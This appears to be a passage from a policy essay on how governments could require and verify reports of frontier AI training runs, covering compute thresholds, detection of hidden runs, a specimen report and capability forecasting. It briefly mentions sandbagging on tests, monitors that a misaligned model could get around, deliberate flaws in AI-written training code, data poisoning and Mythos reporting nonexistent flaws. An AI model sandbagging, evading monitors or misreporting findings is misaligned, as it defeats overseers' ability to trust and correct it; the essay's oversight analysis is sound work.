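**Spending.** A threshold in dollars is easier for legislators to understand, but computation keeps getting cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. At that price, the example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $84 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation, so it would not have covered this run. After three years, $100 million would buy about two and a half times as much computation. A broader measure of cost would also need a rule on whether to count salaries and failed experiments, which companies would otherwise treat differently.

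**The company.** A law can instead cover every developer above a certain size, as several American measures do in part, but this could miss a start-up that raises a few billion dollars and trains a frontier model before it has any revenue. Regulators also can't tell from a company's size when it will train. A size test works better combined with a compute threshold. Developers above a set level of revenue or research spending would file regularly and list their runs above the compute threshold. Start-ups would file for any run above that threshold.

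**Expected capability.** Before training, this trigger would rest on the company's own forecast, so a company could avoid reporting by forecasting low. Test scores are firmer evidence once a checkpoint exists, but small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the results, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging). Capability is therefore more useful as a second trigger, for models that turn out stronger than expected from the computation used to train them. The EU does something similar by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

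### Finding runs that nobody reported

A company may understate a training run or not report it at all. An understated run is easier to catch because officials know it exists and can compare the company's two estimates. To find an undeclared run, they have to start with the chips.

**Data-center reports.** Few organizations own enough chips for a frontier run, and they tend to keep them in a few places. A government can map these clusters from company announcements, compulsory reports by their owners and chipmakers' sales records. According to Erben and colleagues, leading runs usually last two to four months. At 40% utilization, about 24,000 chips like those in the worked example could reach 10^26 FLOP in four months, so a useful map would have to include clusters of that size. President Biden's order set its reporting threshold at about four times that size. A map shows who could do a large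 run, but not whether they did, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

**Cloud-customer reports.** Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. A customer renting 100,000 closely connected chips for 35 days could perform at most 3 × 10^26 operations, or 1.2 × 10^26 at typical utilization. These records can rule out a large training run by a small customer through that provider, but they can't prove that a large customer carried one out. Steady use of tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks would still be a good reason to ask the customer about it.

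The records are less reliable when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and a developer that divides its work among several providers looks smaller to each of them. Another problem for the EU is that about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe. The Commission can still question foreign developers that sell in the EU. It sent its August information requests to Chinese companies too, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but such requests are much weaker than inspections. Where a government cannot compel a cloud provider to hand over records, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request their own and submit them as proof.

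**Audits of usage.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed, anonymized reports on how their chips are used. It also describes spot checks in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but limits what the check can prove. Inspectors could later visit to check the chips for tampering.

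In more ambitious designs, chips would log their own activity for regulators to inspect. This could catch both hidden and understated runs, but in 2025 Erben and colleagues judged that the technology was not yet available and would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies worldwide. *Certified Safe* lists better methods for tracking computation among its three most urgent recommendations, because an approval system would depend on them too.

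**Energy and satellites.** Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared data center, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. Neither shows whether those chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues regard this monitoring as a last resort against developers already suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive. It may be the only option in a country that refuses to cooperate.

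Because larger training runs usually produce better models, officials can estimate a model's training computation from its test scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly accused Alibaba of exceeding the EU threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on computation used while answering. At most, the method can justify questioning a company about a model on the market. It can't reveal a model that a company keeps secret, because it requires access to the model.

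**Whistleblowers.** Employees can disclose the purpose of a training run, which meters and satellites can't detect. This matters most in disputes over classification, such as when a company describes a frontier run as a series of unrelated experiments. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection in the United States. But insiders see only part of the work, and some will stay silent to protect their careers or their shares. Cloud-company staff should have the same protection, since they may notice a run that the developer's employees have agreed not to disclose.

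None of these methods would reliably expose a secret run on its own. Together they would make a secret run risky for a large company in a cooperating country, because the company would have to hide it from chip suppliers, a power company and probably hundreds of employees. They would be much less likely to expose a run abroad, or a run just above the threshold at a company that legitimately operates a huge cluster.

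### Penalties

Detection deters a company only if being caught is worse than reporting. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, so one with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million for a missing notice. Even with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be €60 million, while the notice takes only a few lines. The company's other duties would still apply if it hid the run.

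Belfield suggests that authorities could halt training runs that break the rules, sanction the developer and the data center, and make access to the newest chips conditional on compliance. Losing its chip supply would be worse for a frontier company than almost any fine, because the company could not train its next model. The United States could make that threat more credibly than the EU, which has few of the relevant chip suppliers.

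A company's incentive to hide a run depends mostly on what happens after it reports. If it can still begin on schedule, it has little to gain by concealing the start date. If reporting led to a three-month wait, the company might gain a lead over its rivals by not reporting. A government that requires approval as well as notice would therefore need to be much better at detecting hidden runs than one that requires only notice.

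## What should the report contain, and who should see it?

A company's willingness to report a run also depends on who will read the report. Officials can use far more detail than the company would want a rival or hacker to have, so lawmakers have to decide on the contents and the readers together.

For most of the eight items on his list, Belfield describes the public benefit and the commercial cost of publishing, but does not say which should take priority.

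### Belfield's eight items

The expected start and end dates of training let testers and cyber agencies plan their work. A rival that saw those dates could estimate when to expect the new model and might rush to release its own first. Schools and job centers also need warning, but they don't need the exact day, so exact dates belong in a confidential filing.

The planned amount of computation shows whether a run will cross a legal threshold, but it also lets officials and competitors estimate the model's ability, electricity use and cost. Until release, a range such as "above 10^26 FLOP" could be enough for the public. Some members of Congress want developers to disclose more. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a March 2026 bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must tell the commission and what they must tell the public (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).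 The sponsors' list of measures includes details of the computing power used in training, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*.

A description of the training data lets officials raise concerns about genetic sequences before training starts. They can also ask what the company has done about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data. Companies keep their data sources secret because good data gives them an advantage and, critics allege, because disclosure would help copyright holders sue. A list of websites the company has not yet copied would also show an attacker where to plant harmful examples.

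*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a workable compromise on data. The company would report the number of tokens and mark the types of data it used on a checklist that includes text, video, genetic data and the toxicity of chemicals, but it would not have to name its sources. The completed checklist seems safe to publish.

The report should also state what capabilities the company expects the model to have and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. Developers set these thresholds themselves (Anthropic has AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels) and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Forecasts can be wrong, but if a company expects its model to reach the hacking threshold, cyber agencies have a reason to prepare. Publishing detailed forecasts would show rivals how good the next product will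 be and could show thieves which model is worth stealing, so the public summary could name the threshold and leave out the predicted scores.

Because training can produce surprises, Belfield would also have companies tell officials how they will monitor the model as it develops, including how often they will test checkpoints and what result would make them stop training. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that descriptions of how a company trains a model to behave well rarely expose a weakness, but descriptions of the monitors that catch bad behavior can help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. The company can therefore publish its testing schedule and its rule for stopping, and keep the design of its monitors confidential.

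Belfield's list also includes the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of each cluster. A government can use these details to compare the run with its map of data centers, but saboteurs could use them too. Belfield replies that satellite images already show a large cluster's gas turbines or power lines, and that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training. The second point is weak, because companies can use the same chips to serve customers, so an outsider who can see the building still doesn't know when it is being used for training. McKernon and colleagues would leave out locations and ask mainly for the cluster's total speed. That suits their registry, which records models shortly before release. But a confidential report filed before training should include the address, because a security agency cannot help protect a site it has not been told about.

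Security measures are the most dangerous item to publish in full. Officials need to know who can reach the weights, how the company vets those people and where it needs help, but the same details would help an attacker. Belfield suggests that companies state publicly whether their security is good enough to meet their commitments, and give the details only to governments. Some companies have already disclosed which of RAND's five security levels they work at.

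The evaluation plan is the easiest item to publish. In it, the company lists the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, along with the resources and number of weeks they will have. Companies usually release similar details after training. Hackers might use the list to target the testers, but there are few such organizations and their names are already well known. The dates are more sensitive, since a rival that knew testers would receive the model on July 9 for four weeks could guess that the release would come in August.

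### What other designs would add

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask for more technical detail about upcoming runs, including the model's architecture and its training objectives, such as what earns it a reward. For cybersecurity, they would add a list of the software used in the run and any known flaws in it.

McKernon and colleagues want developers to register a model before public release rather than before training. Early on, they argue, a company cannot assess the model's capabilities or know how much computation fine-tuning will take, and it may train many models that it never releases. They accept that a model can do harm before release and that governments should eventually see models during development. The United States already requires pesticide makers to register before they start manufacturing.

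Their first reason is sound for test results but not for the rest of their form. The experts who advised the European Commission estimated that a company knows the size and architecture of its model one to three months before training.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that a company uses to do its own research, write its training code or generate data. If a company could disclose only a few things about these models, they would choose:

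- how their capabilities differ from those of public models;
- which safeguards the company applies;
- which worrying behaviors it monitors, and how it will respond;
- what share of the changes to its training code a human expert reviews.

The last of these belongs in a report before training, because the older model that helps to build the new one already exists at that point. An error or a deliberate flaw in the code it writes could affect everything that follows.

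Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes reports on automated research modeled on the quarterly and emergency filings that US companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would report the share of computation they devote to autonomous AI research and the share of that research's output that humans check. Because an auditor can verify these figures, the group prefers them to a company's own estimate of how many researcher-hours AI has replaced.

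| Design | Main additions to Belfield's list | When a company can know them |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Architecture, training objectives, software and its known flaws; incidents and near misses | Shortly before training; incidents as they happen |
| McKernon and colleagues | Number of parameters, architecture in outline, whether the public can download the model; test results and uses | Size and architecture before training; test results once there is a checkpoint |
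| Charnock and colleagues | Work given to internal models, how long they run without human direction, human review of their code | Before training for existing models; afterward for the new one |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Share of computation spent on autonomous AI research, share of its output that humans check | At any time, whether or not a run is planned |

### A specimen report

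Larkfield AI, an imaginary company, files this report on January 15, 2027, 45 days before it starts training. The report covers Belfield's eight items and adds one line on AI's role in the work.

| Item | Confidential report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Base training March 1 to May 10; post-training May 11 to July 8 | Nothing yet |
| **Computation** | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP for base training, 5 × 10^25 for post-training | Above 10^26 FLOP |
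| **Model and data** | 1.6 trillion active parameters; 30 trillion tokens, each used once; genetic sequences removed | Text, code and images; no genetic sequences |
| **Expected capability** | Likely to reach the company's hacking threshold; unlikely to reach its biology threshold | May reach the hacking threshold |
| **Monitoring** | Tests a checkpoint every 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about every 12 days; stops if one reaches the hacking threshold before the security upgrade | Regular tests, and the rule for stopping |
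| **Site** | Address and owner; 120,000 rented chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization; 168 megawatts from the grid | In the United States |
| **Security** | 45 people can reach the weights; RAND level 3 now, level 4 from May 1 | Level 3 |
| **Evaluations** | CAISI and a private laboratory, for four weeks from July 9; two engineers to help them; 12 internal testers | Names of the testers; four weeks |
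| **AI's role** | An internal model writes most of the training code; engineers review 30% of its changes | 30% of changes reviewed |

### Checking the figures against one another

An official can check this report with a calculator. At 40% of their peak speed, 120,000 chips perform 4.8 × 10^19 operations a second, or 2.9 × 10^26 operations over 70 days. The standard estimate from parameters and tokens gives the same total. The electricity figure is also consistent with these numbers if each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts.

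Suppose Larkfield had reported 15 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. The model would then need only 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, half of what the chips could do in the time available. Larkfield might plan to use the data twice, or to rent out half the cluster. It might also be training a second model that it has not reported. The official would ask for an explanation and, if it was unconvincing, ask for the cloud provider's usage records.

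The capability a company expects should also fit the amount of computation it plans to use. If a company planned ten times the computation of its last model but forecast no improvement, an official would want to see the small trial runs behind the forecast.

A small gap between the computation a developer reports and the amount implied by the model's size and data is weak evidence of misreporting. McKernon and colleagues would allow errors of 10% on parameters, 10% on computation and 5% on tokens. If a company overstated parameters and tokens and understated computation by those margins, the implied computation would be about 28% higher than the reported figure, even though the company had followed the rules. These margins are for models ready for release, and plans should have wider ones.

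A company that invents one number can invent the others to match, so these checks mostly catch mistakes and clumsy lies. A careful lie is easiest to expose through figures that someone else also holds, such as the cloud provider's chip count or the power company's meter readings. Outsiders can't confirm the number of parameters or tokens without seeing the company's internal records.

### Who reads the confidential version?

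Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive information about upcoming runs. Risk assessments, accounts of incidents and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts, but a developer would have to share its own information to receive anyone else's. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new way to make a model behave well is a safety measure that rivals should perhaps copy, but it may also be a commercial advantage. Before training there are few test results or incidents to share, so nearly all of Larkfield's report would go only to the government.

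Government security can fail too. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China accessed 22.1 million records, and an incident in which a nun and two pacifists entered a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. An agency that held every frontier company's security plans would be a more attractive target than any one of the companies.

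Kolt and colleagues would send reports only to government bodies that can protect the information, understand it, act on it and remain independent. They also suggest sending cybersecurity details to a cyber agency and biological details to a biosecurity agency. Splitting the details limits what a single breach can expose, but one office still needs the dates, chips, data and computation together to compare them.

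Officials could review the most sensitive security details at the company instead of keeping a copy. They may also learn more from an inspection than from a document. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Officials can also take trade secrets with them when they change jobs. Any AI developer would value a hire who had read its competitors' plans, so Americans for Responsible Innovation would restrict moves between examiners and the developers they examine. Collecting fewer secrets reduces the risk too. McKernon and colleagues want a description of the architecture with enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough for a competitor to copy it.

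**Competition law.** Rivals who privately exchange release dates and costs risk breaking antitrust law. Belfield argues that publishing the same information, or giving it to a government, should not cause this problem. Companies that need to compare security practices can share only what is necessary or go through a third party. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would renew a 2015 law that gives antitrust protection for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A planned start date is not a vulnerability or an incident, so this law might not protect companies that exchanged reports like Larkfield's.

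**Public-records law.** Anyone can request US federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on these exemptions to protect its filings. Most of Larkfield's confidential column would probably qualify, but the company would have to trust the agency, and perhaps a court, to agree. A reporting law could remove this doubt by explicitly exempting the confidential part. A state that collected reports would need an exemption in its own records law, because the federal act does not cover state agencies.

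### The case for a public summary

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything confidential at first, letting the public look up only whether a developer had registered a model. They argue that a private registry is quicker to set up because it raises fewer legal questions, meets less resistance from companies and faces less public scrutiny. Avoiding public scrutiny is convenient for the agency, but it is a poor reason for secrecy.

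If nobody outside the government sees any part of a report, only officials can notice when a company breaks a promise to give testers four weeks. Outsiders also can't tell whether the officials are doing their job, which is already a problem with the EU's unpublished notices. Belfield adds that companies might compete to offer better testing if they could see each other's plans.

The main disagreement is over how much to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit required public summaries to safety, evaluation and oversight, and would also require an annual government report that combines the companies' figures. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* calls for companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research. Charnock and colleagues favor a general public report and a detailed private one, and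 suggest releasing some sensitive facts after a short delay.

Delaying publication solves much of the problem for training runs. The agency could publish a summary like Larkfield's when it receives the report, then release the original on the day the model goes on sale, with the security details and the address removed. By then the start date and the amount of computation are much less useful to a rival, and readers can compare the plan with what happened. If the company never releases the model, the agency could publish the original a year after training ends.

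### Developers' objections

In July 2025 Anthropic objected to rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). This is a good reason not to write specific tests into a reporting law. The form can instead include a question about which tests the company plans to run, as Belfield's does.

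Companies also worry that lawyers will use their reports against them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing, and propose a safe harbor, which is protection from liability that arises from reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejects safe harbors for developers, but would not penalize a company just for a truthful disclosure. A law could partly reconcile these positions by establishing that admitting a risk is not itself an offense, while still letting people sue if the model harms them.

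A company may fear for its reputation if it admits to weak safeguards while its rivals stay silent. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from reports that go to other developers and experts. That would rarely hide who is behind a training run of this size, because so few companies can afford one. A mandatory rule is a better answer because it makes every covered company disclose the same things. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they keep reporting.

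Charnock and colleagues raise a more serious concern that disclosure could speed up the race between companies. If one company learns that another has moved much of its computing power into automated research, it may do the same. They would therefore keep precise figures out of public reports. Those figures could still leak, so the seriousness of the concern depends partly on how well the government protects them.

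The paperwork should be manageable. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate its cost, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company first lists its internal models and sets up a reporting routine. They are less confident that outsiders can verify the reports. A company could understate the risks of an internal model that nobody else can examine, although Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

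### When must a company update its report?

Plans change during training, so a report needs rules for updates. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and file a complete new entry when a later version exceeds the previous best by 20% in size, computation, data or a dangerous capability. They consider quarterly updates too burdensome. Charnock and colleagues suggest an update after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants quarterly filings, plus one within four business days of a major change in how far a company has automated its research.

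Fixed update schedules work better for a registry of finished models than for a training run. If Larkfield updated its report on February 28, the day before training started, its next 90-day update would be due on May 29, almost three weeks after base training ended.

A 20% rule for compute can also miss delays, so dates need their own trigger. Larkfield plans to use 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so it could extend base training by about 16 days without exceeding the plan by 20%. CAISI's testers would then be waiting for a model that was two weeks late.

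A reasonable rule for training runs would require an update when:

- the start or end date moves by more than a week;
- the expected computation changes by more than 20%;
- the company changes the site, weakens its security or cuts the time for outside testing;
- a checkpoint reaches a risk threshold, or proves much more capable than forecast.

The company would also report the actual figures when training ends. It could take a week or so to report changes in dates and computation, but the four-business-day deadline seems right for a dangerous checkpoint. If Larkfield's fourth checkpoint, on Sunday, April 18, reached the hacking threshold, the company would have until Thursday, April 22, to report it. Because the security upgrade is not due until May 1, Larkfield's own rule would already have required it to stop training. Officials could check that it had.

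## How well can developers predict a model before training it?

In January, the imaginary company Larkfield AI forecast that its next model would probably reach the company's hacking threshold but probably not its biology threshold. A real developer would have to base such a forecast on much smaller models and past trends. These are a very good guide to training loss and a fair guide to some test scores, but a poor guide to what the model could do for a skilled attacker, which matters most to officials.

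### Extending a curve from small runs

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so a lower loss is better. It falls along a fairly smooth curve as computation grows, and the formula for that curve is a scaling law. It usually has this form:

**loss = irreducible loss + a × (computation)^-b**

No model can get below the irreducible loss, because even a perfect reader cannot always know which word comes next. The developer trains several small models, finds the values of the irreducible loss, a and b that best fit their results, and puts the large run's computation into the formula to predict that run's loss.

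According to the literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), b is about 0.154 for the part of the loss above the floor. At that value, using ten times as much computation reduces that part of the loss by about 30%.

Suppose three small runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP end with losses of 2.50, 2.26 and 2.09. The curve loss = 1.7 + 1,950 × C^(−0.154), where C is training compute in FLOP, fits all three. It gives a loss of 1.89 for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

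The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had ended at 2.08, the same method would have given about 1.85. Many studies leave out the floor. Fitting a curve without a floor to the original three runs would give about 1.74.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that a careful developer can accurately predict a model's final loss. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The forecast came from a curve, levelling off at a minimum loss, that OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

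Such forecasts take little compute. A ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^22 FLOP, which 100,000 modern chips can perform in about four minutes. A company can therefore estimate a model's loss well before it commits to the large run, and a law could reasonably require it to report the estimate.

OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A loss of 1.89 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.6, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens. An agency that collected both the forecast and the final figure could see how well each company predicts its own runs. It could not easily compare companies, because the figures depend on the text each company tests on.

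### From loss to test scores

Developers cannot tell from a loss of 1.89 whether a model can hack into a bank, because general improvement affects particular skills very unevenly. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. But both scored in the bottom 5% in competitive programming, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on one high-school mathematics contest.

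OpenAI forecast one set of GPT-4's scores, on a collection of Python programming problems called HumanEval. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the one group it published in detail and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

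OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its prediction because its method needs small models to solve each problem at least occasionally. If they never do, there is no trend to extrapolate. This limitation matters for dangerous abilities because the tasks that worry officials are often ones that no earlier model could do. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of UK AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten.

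*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains another reason scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% and one wrong answer 35%. A larger model that gives the correct answer 38% gets the question right if that wrong answer falls to 30%, but not if it rises to 40%. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the overall loss is little help with that.

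Researchers have made some progress since then. The usual method is to predict how much probability the model will give to correct answers, then convert that into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes predicting the score directly from training computation, and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks follow a predictable curve.

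*Signal and Noise* (2025) tests such forecasts by fitting a curve to models of 190 million to 1 billion parameters and using it to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. It expresses the error as a share of the true score, so a forecast of 60% for a model that scores 50% is off by 20%. Benchmarks with less random variation gave smaller errors, so a reporting form should ask for forecasts on such benchmarks. However, the 13-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth of the size of Larkfield's model.

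People without access to small runs do much worse. In a pilot for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven PhD students in the field predicted test scores from descriptions of the tests. Their average error was 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the mean score. An official who receives only a description of a planned model should not expect to do better, so the company has to provide the forecast and the small runs it is based on.

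### Trends that speed up

A developer can also predict a model's abilities by extending the trend in released models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this method on four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked each curve against models released later, mainly over the following six months.

On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models at the start of 2024, because the first ones came out later that year. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line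 did best. A company that predicted one test correctly could therefore have been badly wrong about another.

METR's time horizon shows how quickly a reasonable forecast can go out of date. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, put the best models at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a forecast of about six hours. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They used harder tasks than the 2025 team, so the comparison is approximate, but the change in tasks alone can't explain a fourfold difference.

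For a forecast made before training, the cost of choosing the wrong trend grows with the lead period:

| Time ahead | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Larkfield filed its report about seven months before the likely release of its model, and that gap alone could make its forecast off by a factor of two.

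Specialists have also underestimated AI progress over shorter periods. One METR researcher published predictions for 2026 on January 14. About a month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative. Another post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, they were still growing about tenfold a year.

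Part of the reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. An official who relied on Anthropic's planned FLOP and the old trend would therefore have underestimated its models' scores.

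Anthropic makes its own forecasts. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account that the company shared "forecasts of a future model's metrics" with the assessors. If a law required forecasts, Anthropic, at least, would already have some to report.

### How precisely can anyone measure the result?

Judging a forecast requires measuring the finished model, and that measurement can be very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January test suite and estimated the times for the rest. A forecast of "about 30 hours" would have been hard to prove wrong for most of 2026, though METR's newer, longer tasks should help.

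Tests also differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's data with the benchmark trend and finds that the trend overstates the length of real tasks agents can complete with 80% success by a factor of 33. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the exact multiple means little,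 but the gap is clearly large.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but they would have overestimated how well models do real work if they had treated those scores as a measure of it. Hacking probably resembles the benchmarks more than most work does, because an attacker can check immediately whether an exploit runs. Helping a novice make a biological weapon involves weeks of laboratory work that no computer can score, so I expect forecasts of how well a model can do this to be much less reliable.

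### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the trend in AI models' hacking ability. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known software flaws, and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

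If Anthropic had relied on that line before training, it would have told cyber agencies to expect this level of skill around November, and they would have met it in April. Anthropic had its own small runs and internal tests, so its real forecast may have been better, but a forecast from its own earlier models might have been worse. Naam found that, on a measure of general ability, Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the whole industry, because earlier Claude models had lagged behind OpenAI's. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that analysis.

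The choice of test also mattered. Many of the hacking tests in use when Mythos appeared were too easy to show a difference between it and GPT-5.5. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed the gap. A company cannot forecast a model's score on a test that does not exist yet. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, also describes uneven progress, with continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

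Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that the April version was much better. Evaluators who tested only the early version would have missed most of the jump in hacking ability.

Mythos's improvement at finding flaws is even harder to judge than its improvement at exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four that did not exist. If Anthropic had predicted before training that the model would be "much better at finding flaws", experts would still have been arguing in June about whether the prediction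 was right.

Governments have reason to distrust a single growth rate. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that the UK government now thinks AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, after previously saying eight. The new rate implies an eightfold increase over a year, compared with about threefold at the old rate.

### What happens after base training

Scaling laws describe base training, and much of a model's usefulness now comes from post-training. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training as after it, but post-training makes a bigger difference to the exam scores of reasoning models.

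When a company files a report, it may not have chosen, or even invented, the post-training methods it will use. It can state which methods its forecast assumes and say that the forecast will change if it finds a better one.

A model usually works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run code, search the web and try again after an error. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by experimenting on a set of practice tasks, so the best scaffold for a model isn't known before the model is built. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold in some of its hacking tests and limits how much text the model can process. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* quotes UK AISI acknowledging that this understates what models can do.

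Developers can partly predict how much a model will improve when more computation is spent on using it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* includes a formula for forecasting the effect of repeated attempts at coding problems. If a model has a 10% chance of producing a working exploit on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but an attacker who keeps trying will still do better than a one-attempt test suggests.

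For months after a model's release, users keep finding better ways to prompt it. A forecast made before training can't account for techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

A useful forecast therefore has to state the test conditions. For example, a forecast of "40% on ExploitGym" means little unless the company also states which tools the model will have, how many attempts it will get and how much computation it may use on each attempt.

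### Are early reports just guesswork?

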